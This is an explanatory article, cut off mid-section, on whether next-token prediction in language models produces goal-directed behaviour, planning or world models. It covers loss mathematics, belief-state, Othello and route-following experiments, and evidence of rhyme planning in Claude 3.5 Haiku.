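# Next-token prediction and whether it produces goal-directed or information-seeking behaviour in language models

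## What is a language model trained to do?

A language model is a program that computes how probable each possible next word is, given a stretch of text. Such programs are the core of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Developers train them in phases. In the first phase, pretraining, the model works through a very large body of existing text and is repeatedly adjusted to give a higher probability to the word that actually came next. The model doesn't choose this text, and its predictions don't affect what comes next in it. Yet the finished systems write plans, carry out tasks that take hours, and sometimes run a search before they answer. Researchers disagree about how much of this behaviour comes from prediction and how much from later training, and about whether "goal" is the right word for anything a text predictor has.

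The idea of learning about language through prediction dates from the late 1940s and early 1950s. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had people guess a passage letter by letter and told them the right letter after each miss. They missed mostly at the beginnings of words, where many continuations are possible. The standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes pretraining as much the same game, with a program guessing its way through billions of words.

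### Tokens and the transformer

Language models predict text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each model has a fixed list of tokens, typically 50,000 to 200,000 according to *From Tokens to Agents* (Barolo, 2026), a guide for researchers in other fields. An algorithm chooses the tokens by how often they occur, so that even a rare or new word can be split into pieces on the list. Most tokens in English text are whole words, but words in other languages are split more often. Jurafsky and Martin count 27 tokens in the 12-word German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy.

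Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A neural network is a long series of simple calculations whose result depends on adjustable numbers called weights. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion of them. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers called a vector, then passes the vectors through a stack of similarly structured blocks, often dozens deep. Each block has two main steps. First, attention adds information from earlier tokens to each token's vector, drawing more on the relevant ones. Then a small network transforms each vector separately. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, "The chicken didn't cross the road because it", the vector for "it" draws heavily on "chicken" and "road", since "it" could still refer to either.

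The design prevents later tokens from contributing to earlier vectors, because a model with access to later tokens could copy the next token instead of predicting it. A final output layer gives every token on the list a score. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by raising the constant e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. In a toy example from Jurafsky and Martin, the text so far is "So long and thanks for" and the list has only four words. The scores 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 become probabilities of 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that".

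### What the loss measures

The text itself supplies the right answer, so nobody has to label anything. Say the next word is "all". The loss on this prediction is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to "all". With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, and the loss is −log₂ 0.44, or 1.18 bits. A probability of 0.9 would have cost 0.15 bits, and a probability of 0.01 would have cost 6.64. The average over all T predictions in a batch of text is the cross-entropy loss:

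loss = −(1/T) × Σ log p(actual next token | all tokens before it)

Training lowers the loss by gradient descent. For each weight, a procedure called backpropagation calculates how much a small increase would raise or lower the loss. Every weight then moves a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and the process repeats with the next batch. At the output layer, with natural logarithms, the slope of the loss with respect to a token's score is the probability the model gave that token, minus 1 if that token actually came next. In the toy example the slopes are −0.56 for "all", +0.33 for "the", +0.15 for "your" and +0.08 for "that". So the correction pushes the score of "all" up and the other three down in proportion to their probabilities. If the model had already given "all" a probability near 1, almost nothing would have changed. This is the only feedback in pretraining, and it doesn't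 measure whether the sentence was true, useful or kind.

Even a perfect predictor would have some loss, because text is partly unpredictable. Suppose that the words "The box was" continue with "empty" 70% of the time and with "full" 30% of the time, and that a model gives each a probability of 0.5. Whichever word comes, the loss is 1 bit, so the average is 1 bit. A model that had the probabilities exactly right would average 0.7 × 0.515 + 0.3 × 1.737 = 0.881 bits. That figure is the entropy of the continuation, and nothing that sees only these three words can do better. The remaining 0.119 bits are the model's own error. Their technical name is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the model from the true distribution:

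cross-entropy loss = entropy of the text + divergence of the model from it

1 bit = 0.881 bits + 0.119 bits

*Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) explains these quantities in terms of data compression. The cross-entropy is the average number of bits needed to store the text with a code based on the model's probabilities. The divergence is the number of bits wasted because the code fits the wrong distribution.

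Only the divergence depends on the weights, so lowering the loss means bringing the model's probabilities closer to those of the text. *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (2020) states as a proposition that the true distribution is the one that minimises the loss. Overstating the probability of the most likely word therefore raises the average loss. A model that gave "empty" a probability of 0.9 would be right about which word is most likely, but its average loss would rise to 1.103 bits, worse than that of the model that split its probability evenly.

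Nobody knows the true probabilities for real text, and the loss is a single number. As *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) points out, inspecting that number does not reveal how much of it is entropy and how much is error. One approach is to compare many models on the same text and use the lowest loss as an upper bound on the entropy. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) does this and gets about 0.71 bits per byte, where a byte is roughly one letter of English. The true entropy could be lower, since a better model might achieve a lower loss.

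### Training on true text, generating from its own

During pretraining, the model always continues from the real text. If it has seen "So long and thanks for" and gives most of its probability to "the", but the next word is "all", it still makes its next prediction from "So long and thanks for all". This is known as teacher forcing (Jurafsky and Martin). Its practical advantage is that a transformer can make its predictions for every position at once, because the whole passage is known in advance. It also prevents any prediction from affecting the text the model is given next.

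The pretraining loss is calculated only from the probability the model gave to the actual next token, so the model does not generate any text during pretraining. Barolo inaccurately describes training as a comparison between a token sampled from the model and the correct one.

To generate text, a program runs the model repeatedly. After each run, it draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities and adds it to the end of the text, which becomes the input for the next run. It stops when it draws a special end token or reaches a length limit. From the second token onwards, the model's input includes its own output, which never happens under teacher forcing.

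Whoever runs the loop also chooses how to draw each token, and this choice, made after training, partly determines how adventurous the model's prose looks. Always taking the most likely token gives dull, repetitive text. Drawing from the unaltered probabilities occasionally produces an odd token that derails the sentence, because each odd token is improbable but there are so many of them. A common compromise is to divide all the scores by a number, called the temperature, before the softmax. In the toy example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.95.

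### Base models and post-trained models

A base model has only been through pretraining, and all later training is called post-training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows the difference with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Llama 3.1 405B continues with "George W. Bush", then moves on to other politicians, an executive order, a law on internet gambling, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by post-training the same base model, replies in two sentences that it was George W. Bush and that he served two terms, with the dates.

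Both models have learned the fact, but they respond to the prompt differently, and the result can be more awkward than a rambling answer. Jurafsky and Martin cite a well-known failure of an early GPT model. Asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it wrote "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old." This is a reasonable continuation, since the original request might appear in a list of similar requests. A base model can answer questions if the surrounding text makes an answer likely to come next. If "Q:" comes before a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species* and "A:" comes after it, "Charles" becomes probable, then "Darwin".

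Post-training usually begins with instruction tuning, which trains the model on written requests paired with good responses. It then moves to preference alignment, which uses judgements by people or other models about which of two responses is better, and to reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Instruction tuning uses the same cross-entropy loss as pretraining, on different text, so not all post-training is based on reward. A model that has had only pretraining and instruction tuning can behave like a helpful assistant, even though all its training has been next-token prediction.

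### Two objectives side by side

Reinforcement learning changes what the training adds up. Write θ for the weights, p for the probability that the model with those weights gives to a text, and r for a reward, a number that scores an output. The two objectives are then:

Pretraining: choose θ to minimise the average of −log p(text), over texts from a fixed collection.

Reinforcement learning: choose θ to maximise the average of r(prompt, output), over outputs that the model itself produces.

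The logarithm of a text's probability is the sum of the logarithms of its tokens' probabilities, so the pretraining objective is equivalent to the token-by-token loss, apart from how one averages over length. The important difference between pretraining and reinforcement learning is what each averages over. Pretraining uses a fixed collection of texts, so changing the weights changes only how well the model scores on them. In reinforcement learning, the model produces the outputs, so changing the weights also changes which outputs are averaged.

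In the box example, a model predicts best when it gives "empty" a probability of 0.7 and "full" 0.3. If the model instead produces the word itself and gets a reward of 1 for "full" and 0 for "empty", its average reward equals the probability it gives "full". The best value for that probability is 1, however often people write "full". In practice, as Lambert explains, developers usually subtract a penalty to keep the model from drifting too far from the one they started with. The penalty is a constant β times the divergence between the two models. If the starting model gave "full" 0.3, then with β = 1 (and natural logarithms) the probability of "full" that maximizes reward minus penalty is about 0.54. With β = 0.1, the penalty is so weak that this probability rises above 0.999.

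During pretraining, a model cannot lower its loss by making the text more predictable, because the text is already written. It would have a very low loss on a page that repeated one word a thousand times, but it has no way to bring such a page about. Under reinforcement learning, by contrast, outputs that receive more reward become more frequent, whatever the reason for the reward.

The network's architecture can stay the same throughout training. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) defines a policy, the part of an agent that selects its actions, as a mapping from everything that has happened so far to a probability for each possible action. A next-token predictor has this form if we treat tokens as actions. We therefore can't tell from the architecture whether a given model is "merely" a predictor. That depends on how it was trained and what it has learned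 to compute.

### What would count as a goal, or as seeking information

Goal-directed and information-seeking behaviour need working definitions that do not depend on how human the output sounds. Goal-directed behaviour means choosing actions because they are expected to lead to preferred outcomes. Information-seeking behaviour means choosing actions because their results are expected to reduce uncertainty.

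A system can be goal-directed or information-seeking without being both. A route planner with a complete map and known travel times is goal-directed because it works out where each sequence of turns would lead and picks the one that reaches the address soonest, but it has nothing to find out. A program that looks for the fault in a circuit seeks information by picking whichever measurement divides the remaining possible faults most evenly, but it has no preference about which component is broken. Here, "outcome" means a state of the world outside the system's own knowledge. If knowing more counted as a preferred outcome, every information-seeking system would be goal-directed by definition.

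Lambert introduces reinforcement learning with a thermostat that earns a reward whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F. By trial and error, it learns to turn the heater on below 70°F and off otherwise. Training kept this rule because of its consequences, but the finished thermostat only compares two numbers, and expected consequences play no part in its choice. By the definition above, it is not goal-directed, even though a reward shaped it and it keeps the room warm. Reward in training therefore does not guarantee goal-directed behaviour afterwards, and we also can't assume that training without reward rules it out. The definitions depend on why a system acts as it does, which an experimenter can test by changing what an action would lead to and checking whether the system's choice changes too.

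The language models that people use today have been trained both by next-token prediction and by reinforcement learning. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text, including prompts and preference data from reinforcement learning. OpenAI writes in the system card for GPT-5.5 that its reasoning models learn to reason through reinforcement learning. For DeepSeek's R1, an early reasoning model, Lambert puts reinforcement learning at 147,000 processor-hours, about 5% of the 2.8 million used for pretraining, and adds that the share at the leading laboratories has grown a great deal since. The question about goals and information-seeking therefore has to be asked about each phase separately. When a deployed assistant stops to ask what its user meant, that behaviour alone does not show whether prediction or reward produced the habit.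 Finding out requires testing a base model, or comparing copies of one model from successive stages of its training.

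## What does a model have to learn to predict text well?

The training loss depends only on the probability a model assigns to the actual next token, but many researchers expect the model to also learn about the things that text describes, because that knowledge improves its predictions. The argument goes back to Shannon's guessing game.

### From guessing to compression

In a 1951 paper, Shannon had a person guess text one letter at a time and recorded how many tries each letter took. On one sentence of 102 characters, the guesser got 79 right on the first try and needed more than five tries for only eight. Shannon pointed out that anyone who made the same guesses in the same order could recover the sentence from the list of counts, by writing down the first guess wherever the list has a 1 and the fourth wherever it has a 4. From such counts he estimated that English has between 0.6 and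 1.3 bits of entropy per letter for a reader who knows the preceding 100 letters, compared with 4.75 bits for a random choice among 26 letters and a space.

A language model can replace the ranked guesses with probabilities. The method, arithmetic coding, divides the interval from 0 to 1 into segments, one per possible next token, each as wide as that token's probability. It keeps the segment for the actual next token and divides that segment in the same way for the token after it. If "all" had a probability of 0.44 and the token after it 0.5, the remaining segment is 0.22 wide. Someone with the same model can recover the text from any number inside the last segment, and writing one down takes about −log₂(width) bits. The width is the product of the actual tokens' probabilities, so the file size is the sum of the losses on those tokens, to within a bit or two.

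Word statistics alone can compress text only so far. For example, on a page of lines like "351 × 373 = 130923", a model that has learned only that six digits come next needs log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, for each digit, which is about 20 bits a line, while a model that can multiply needs almost no bits. To save all those bits, a model must either memorise all 810,000 multiplications of two three-digit numbers or do the arithmetic. Text about chess games, weather and quarrels also contains regularities, and modelling the processes behind them should save bits in the same way.

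### How hard can prediction get?

In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, argued against the assumption that a model trained on human text can't become more capable than the people who wrote it. Suppose a web page lists products of two primes, each followed by its factors, such as "8633, 89, 97". The person who made the list only had to multiply two primes, which is easy. But the product comes first in the text, so the model has to factor it to predict the next number. A little trial division is enough for 8,633, but if the product is 1,024 bits long, a model that can't factor it has a prediction loss of roughly 500 bits on the first prime.

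Yudkowsky also points out that a person may spend an hour writing a verse that the model has to predict immediately. People make mistakes without trying, but predicting which mistake a writer will make requires knowing that writer well. He concludes that the training task is harder than being a human writer, and that a system that became good at it might not think the way people do.

Critics granted that human ability doesn't cap performance on the task, but replied that a task's difficulty doesn't determine how a system solves it, or whether it does. One of them imagined a game of rock-paper-scissors in which you see your opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play is very hard because it requires breaking the encryption, but a player who ignores the message still wins a third of the time without any skill. A model of limited size could likewise treat the primes as random digits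 and use its capacity for grammar and common facts, where it saves far more bits. The critics added that human brains also predict their sensory input, and that task has no upper limit either.

Another reply was that a model may forecast an event badly when asked directly, but better when it continues a text in which somebody reasons about the event step by step. If so, part of its skill would come from reproducing steps that people wrote down, rather than from a deeper method of predicting those people.

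Yudkowsky's argument shows that learning to predict human text need not limit a model to human ability, but it doesn't show how much of the process behind the text any particular model has learned. I think the critics are right that this has to be settled by experiment.

### What an ideal predictor keeps track of

For simple artificial sources, we can calculate exactly what a perfect predictor needs. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a source that endlessly repeats a 0, a 1 and a random digit. The source has three hidden states, one for each place in the cycle. A reader who starts in the middle sees only digits and has to work out the place. At any moment, the reader can assign a probability to each of the three states, and this list of probabilities is called a belief state.

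Each new token x changes the belief state η by a fixed rule:

new η = η T(x) / (sum of the entries of η T(x))

Here T(x) is a table of the probabilities that the source, in a given state, produces x and moves to another given state. If each place starts with probability 1/3 and the first digit is a 1, that digit is either the fixed 1 (probability 1/3) or the random digit (1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6). Rescaled to add up to 1, these probabilities become 2/3 and 1/3. If the second digit is also a 1, it must be the random digit, so the next digit is certain to be 0.

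A model may need to track distinctions that don't affect the next token because they affect later ones. In a source that repeats 0, 1, and a random digit, the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 after both "01" and "10". But "010" is always followed by 0, and "100" is always followed by 1. A model that treated "01" and "10" as the same would predict the next digit equally well but the one after it less accurately. An ideal predictor of this source needs seven belief states, although the source has only three, because the predictor can be uncertain about its position in the cycle in several ways. In this precise sense, predicting can require more than generating, as Yudkowsky argued.

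Shai and colleagues tested whether transformers learn belief states by training a small one on a source with three hidden states and three tokens. The correct belief states for this source form a fractal when plotted in a triangle. The researchers fitted a linear map from the transformer's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to a prediction, to these belief states, and the mapped points reproduced the fractal. When they shuffled which belief state belonged to which input, the mapped points collapsed to the centre of the triangle, so the pattern wasn't an artefact of the fitting.

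Another experiment used a source that produces two random bits and then a third that depends on whether the two differ. Many of its 36 belief states lead to the same next-token probabilities. Distances between the transformer's representations closely followed the distances between belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) and only loosely followed the distances between next-token predictions (0.31). The transformer had kept information about tokens further ahead, even though each term of its loss concerns a single next token. This doesn't show whether models choose particular later words in advance. The networks and sources were also tiny, and nobody can write down the hidden states of the process that generates internet text.

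### The author as a hidden state

Inferring who is writing helps a model predict ordinary text, because a writer's beliefs and aims influence the wording even when the text doesn't state them. Jacob Andreas made this case in *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022).

Suppose half the posts about a mayor come from supporters, who call her decisions "bold" nine times in ten and "reckless" otherwise, and half come from opponents, who do the reverse. A model that ignores who is writing gives each word a probability of 0.5 and has a loss of 1 bit on each description. After one "bold", the probability that the author is a supporter is 0.9, and the probability that the same author's next description is "bold" is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. A model that uses this inference has an average loss of 0.68 bits on that next description. Inferring an author's aim can reduce loss in the same way, since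 a salesman and a disappointed customer describe a car differently.

Andreas claims only that a model can represent properties of an author who would plausibly have written the preceding text, and that those properties then influence the continuation much as a person's intentions influence their writing. The training text contains authors who contradict one another, so there is no reason to expect the model to hold a single set of beliefs. Andreas supported the claim with a survey of experiments and described the models of the time as error-prone. Whether a model that can represent anybody's goals has any of its own is a separate question, which depends on personas. Text also records what people do and what happens next. Zhu notes that next-token prediction can therefore teach a model which action fits a situation, what an action leads to, and which action explains a change.

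### Othello-GPT

It's hard to check what a model has inferred from natural text, so researchers turned to board games, where the hidden state is known exactly. In Othello, two players place discs on an 8×8 board and flip any enemy discs they trap in a line. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer on lists of moves such as "C5, D6". They gave it no board, no rules and no reward for winning. They trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 112,000 games between human players, mostly from championships.

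The top prediction of the model trained on random games was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the version trained on championship games and 93.29% for an untrained network. To rule out memorisation, the researchers trained a model without any of the games that began with one particular opening move out of the four possible, which make up a quarter of the possible games. The error rate rose only to 0.02%.

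They then looked for the board inside the network with probes, small separate classifiers trained to read the contents of each square from the activations. At the best layer, the probes misclassified 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% in an untrained network. Because the network could encode the board without using it, the researchers altered the activations until the probe's output showed that one disc had changed colour, then let the model finish its computation. If the model used the board, its predictions should now match the legal moves on the altered board. They did, with an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 when the activations were left unaltered. The intervention worked even for boards that no legal game can reach.

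Li and colleagues needed a nonlinear probe because a linear one misread at least a fifth of the squares. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) traced these errors to how the network records discs, which is as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. A linear probe for "mine" and "yours" was right on up to 99.6% of squares, and adding a single vector at each layer was enough to flip a disc in the network's representation of the board. However, from about the middle of the game onwards, the network often computed the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board, so it apparently also has a shortcut for crowded boards.

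*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) interprets results from training language models on Othello games as support for the view that they learn rules rather than memorise patterns. But *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) warns that probes may make a model's representation of the world appear sound when it is not.

### Good directions from a bad map

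Good predictions can mislead us about what a model has learned. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme example, a game in which two players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until the board is full. A model that always gives every column a probability of 1/7 uses no information about the board, yet its prediction is a legal move in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full.

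Checking one move at a time is therefore a weak test, so Vafa and colleagues checked longer continuations. A model should allow the same continuations after two routes to the same place, and different ones after routes to different places. They trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions between points in Manhattan, using a map of 4,580 intersections. One learned from shortest paths, one from shortest paths on maps with slightly altered distances, and one from random walks.

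| Training routes | Next turn is legal | Same place recognised | Different places told apart | Valid routes with 10% random detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | ~100% | 10% | 20% | 8% |
| Altered shortest paths | ~100% | 5% | 24% | 3% |
| Random walks | ~100% | 50% | 100% | ~100% |

The shortest-path model found the shortest route between new pairs of points 97% of the time. But when the researchers replaced one turn in ten with a random legal turn, the model nearly always failed to reach the destination by a valid route. They also reconstructed the street map implied by the random-walk model's directions, and even that map had streets running in impossible directions and passing over other streets. Occasional errors can't explain this, because the reconstructed map stayed close to the real one when the researchers added errors at the same rate to correct directions.

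The difference between the training sets seems to me the most useful part of the result. Shortest paths never show what to do after a wrong turn, whereas random walks go everywhere. The pattern was the same in Othello, where the model trained on random games did well on the new tests and the one trained on championship games did badly, though the two had looked similar on ordinary probes.

### Kepler without Newton

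A follow-up paper, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025), tested whether a transformer trained to predict planets' positions had learned Newton's law of gravity. Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, and Newton later explained them by a force that weakens with the square of the distance. The researchers trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted positions almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999). They then trained it a little further to output the force on each planet, which should have been easy if it already used Newton's law. Its force predictions were poor, and the formulas that best fitted them were nonsense that changed from one sample of solar systems to the next. A comparison method that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered the correct law every time.

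The same paper includes a small test of o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were leading language models in mid-2025. Each model received a planet's positions with ten force values and had to fill in the rest, without being told that the values were forces. Most of the results were poor. I wouldn't put much weight on this test, because it covered only five solar systems and newer models have since surpassed these three.

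*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) explains what went wrong in the larger experiment. The original model read each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens, and nothing in that encoding indicated that neighbouring tokens stood for neighbouring places. Liu and colleagues switched to continuous coordinates and added noise during training to make the model robust to its own errors. They then varied how many past positions the transformer could use. With only two, its activations encoded the force almost exactly (R² of about 0.999). With 100, they encoded the dimensions of the ellipse just as precisely (0.998) but the force less well (about 0.9).

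The version that fitted ellipses also predicted better, because a curve through many points is less sensitive to noise. So a transformer can learn something close to Newton's law, but here learning it didn't give the best predictions. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) similarly argues that in economics, predictive success alone doesn't show that a model has found the right structure, and that different tests for such structure can disagree.

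### When the likely answer is wrong

Training on prediction also leaves habits that are useful for prediction and harmful elsewhere. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, derive one of them from Bayes' rule:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

If a task has only one right answer, how common that answer is in general text should make no difference. But a model that is slightly unsure of its decoding will lean towards common outputs. Suppose it is deciphering a message and, judging by the letters alone, the correct but odd sentence is 9 times as likely as a familiar one. If the familiar sentence is 100 times as common in general, the model will still give it a probability of about 92%.

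The researchers tested this on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with tasks that a short program can do perfectly. One was to decode a cipher that shifts every letter 13 places. They used sentences from news articles, versions of those sentences with some words replaced by unlikely ones, and shuffled copies of the altered versions. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the original sentences and 13% of the shuffled ones. It reversed a list of words correctly 97% of the time when the result was a likely sentence and 53% when it wasn't. Rare versions of a task were also harder. Given a cipher with the less common shift of 12, GPT-4 turned "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" into "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

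Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems weakened the effect. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of the tests on a preview version of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. The model was nearly perfect at making acronyms from either the first or the second letters of words, though it used far more reasoning tokens for the rarer second-letter version. Its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 92% for the most likely sentences to 47% for the least likely. The percentages are out of date, because all these models are old and a current system that can run code doesn't need to decode a cipher letter by letter. But the results show that the effect can survive training for a different purpose.

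### What a low loss guarantees

A perfect predictor gives the right probabilities in every context that occurs. Vafa and colleagues prove that, for sources with a finite number of states, a model that always allows exactly the valid next tokens also allows exactly the valid sequences of any length, and in that sense has recovered the structure of its world.

Real models are only close to perfect, and a small average error still allows large errors in rare contexts. Suppose the model's average divergence from the true distribution is ε bits per token. Divergence is never negative, so in contexts that make up a fraction f of the text, the average can't exceed ε/f. With ε = 0.001, contexts that make up half the text can be off by at most 0.002 bits on average. Contexts that make up one token in 10,000 can be off by 10 bits, which would mean giving the right token about a thousandth of its true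 probability. There is no limit on the error in contexts that never occur in the text, such as a taxi being forced off the shortest path when the model has only seen shortest paths.

The guarantee also covers only the probabilities, not how the network computes them. A model that fits an ellipse to an orbit and one that calculates gravity can make the same predictions, and they then have the same loss unless something like noise or a short context makes their predictions differ. Broad and varied data make a model more likely to track what is really going on, because shortcuts fail more often. For ordinary text, I therefore expect a good predictor to keep track of whatever affects many words and is easy to track, such as the topic, who is present in a scene, and what the author believes and wants. I'm much less confident that it would track anything that rarely changes the next word. It is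 also disputed whether tracking these things amounts to understanding them, and a low loss isn't enough to settle that.

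## Does predicting one token at a time prevent planning ahead?

Researchers have tested whether language models plan ahead, and the answer depends on the model, the task and the definition of planning. People who write rhymes often choose the last word of a line before they write the first. Many people assume that language models do nothing similar, because the models produce one token at a time and can't go back to change earlier ones. A model can keep track of a chess position or an author's opinions and still choose each word without preparing for the end of the sentence.

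### What the chain rule allows

The mathematics of probability puts no obstacle in the way. By the chain rule, the probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it:

P(x₁, x₂, …, x_T) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})

For any distribution over texts, even one that contains only flawless sonnets, a program that has the right probabilities and draws one token at a time will produce each text exactly as often as it should. *Multi-Token Prediction via Self-Distillation* (Kirchenbauer, Hans and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a training set with two sentences, "The zookeeper fed the panda bamboo" and "The zookeeper fed the lion ...". A program that draws one word at a time picks "panda" or "lion" with probability 0.5 each, and then the matching food with probability 1. If it instead drew both words at once, independently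 of each other, it would give the panda meat or the lion bamboo half the time.

The correct probability of a token also depends on what could come after it, because it is the total probability of all the continuations that begin with that token. Suppose "Someone who handles financial records is" continues with "an accountant" 70% of the time, "an auditor" 10% and "a bookkeeper" 20%. The probability of "an" is then 80%. A model that chose articles by their overall frequency would wrongly favour "a", which is much more common in English. To predict "an" correctly, the model has to give weight to nouns it has not yet produced.

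Predicting one token at a time can produce any text and any distribution over texts, so any limit must come from what the network can calculate and what training teaches it. Working out the exact probability of the first move in a winning chess game could require playing out the game, but a transformer does a fixed amount of calculation per token. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) cite the argument that a system with constant time per token can't be doing principled reasoning on its own. They reply that people also have limited planning abilities but still plan ahead when they speak, and that rhyming needs only modest foresight. A transformer can also start a calculation at one token and finish it at a later one.

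### How later tokens train earlier calculations

Training rewards a model for preparing later predictions, even though each term of the loss scores only one prediction. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) explains why. When a transformer makes its tenth prediction, attention draws on the vectors it calculated at the first nine positions. If a different vector at position 4 would have improved the tenth prediction, backpropagation carries that correction back to the weights that produced the original vector.

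If the model had a separate copy of its weights at each position, these corrections could be counted separately. In a passage with three predictions, the loss on the first would depend on one copy, the second on two and the third on all three. That gives six slopes, one for each copy that each loss depends on. Training would use three of them to adjust the calculation at a position to help the prediction made there, and the other three to help a later prediction. With 64 predictions, 64 slopes would be for the current prediction and 2,016 for later ones. A real transformer uses the same weights at every position, so training adds all the slopes together.

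A model could therefore learn to calculate things that are useless at the current position but useful later, which Wu and colleagues call pre-caching. Finding information about later tokens in a model's activations doesn't prove pre-caching, because information that helps predict the next word, such as the topic of the sentence, often helps predict later words too. Under what they call the breadcrumbs hypothesis, a model calculates only what it needs to predict the next token, and later positions reuse the results.

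To tell these apart, Wu and colleagues removed all the gradients that serve later predictions during training. The resulting "myopic" model can still use the vectors at earlier positions, but training never adjusts those vectors to help predict later tokens. Its extra loss compared with an ordinarily trained model measures how much pre-caching helped.

The researchers first built a task that should require a model to prepare for later tokens. At each position, the model receives a random number x and the result of a coin toss that lands heads with probability p. It has to output x on tails, and the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers on heads. The sine for the current number is never needed immediately, but may be needed at any of the next ten positions. A two-layer transformer can calculate each sine in its first layer when the number arrives, then add up ten stored sines in its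 second. Without this preparation, it would have to calculate ten sines at once in the second layer.

With p = 0.3, the loss (adjusted for how often heads come up) was 0.0030 after ordinary training and 1.03 after myopic training. A model that always output zero would have had a loss of 1.26, so the myopic model had learned very little. With p = 0.01, any given sine has a 90% chance of never being needed, yet the ordinary model calculated sines in advance and had a loss of 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic model.

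The difference was small on ordinary English. Wu and colleagues trained networks with the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model with 124 million weights, on 4.6 million passages of up to 64 tokens. The loss was 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that saw only the current token had a loss of 5.33. Access to earlier tokens therefore lowered the loss by 2.05 in the ordinary model and by 1.93, or 94% as much, in the myopic model, which did no pre-caching. The ordinary model also gave up little accuracy on the current token to prepare for later ones. A second network that read the ordinary model's stored vectors, and did not have to prepare anything for later tokens, reached a loss of 3.26, only 0.02 lower.

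Pre-caching mattered more in larger models. In open Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion weights, the disadvantage of myopic training increased with size. Wu and colleagues started from models that had already had ordinary pretraining, because they had too little data to train the larger ones from scratch. Part of the disadvantage may therefore come from losing calculations the models had already learned. Even so, next-token training clearly can reward preparation, and the largest model tested is small by current standards.

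### A rabbit before the line begins

Storing a useful number for later is a weak form of planning. A stronger form would be to pick a later word first, then choose the words in between to lead up to it. Rhyming couplets are a convenient test because the rhyme constrains the last word of the second line, which comes several tokens after that line begins.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, the first line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers broke the network's activations down into features, patterns that each respond to one recognisable concept, and traced which features influenced which. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected the model to improvise,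 writing a sensible line and selecting a rhyme only at the last word.

When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote about "a powerful habit" instead, so the words before the rhyme changed too. When they added a feature for "green", which doesn't rhyme with "grab it", the line tended to end in "green". They added "rabbit" or "green" in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended its line with the added word 70% of the time. In the carrot couplet, the intervention worked only at the line break.

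The team found features for a planned word in about half of the poems it examined. Its method could have missed some plans, or the model, Haiku, may not always plan. Haiku had also been post-trained, so the experiment can't show whether next-token prediction alone would have produced this planning.

### Rhymes in open models

Outsiders can't repeat the experiment on Haiku, because Anthropic doesn't publish its weights. Four groups have since looked for planning in models that anyone can download, and they disagree on how much of it there is, partly because they count different things.

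Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set two conditions for planning. A representation of a later word must cause the model to produce that word, which they call forward planning. It must also cause the model to choose earlier words that prepare for it, which they call backward planning. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", for instance, a model may already represent "Austin" when it reads "Texas", but it doesn't need that representation to choose "is". Being able to predict a later word from a model's activations isn't enough to meet either condition, because output can be predictable without being planned, as when a program prints 0, 2, 4, 6.

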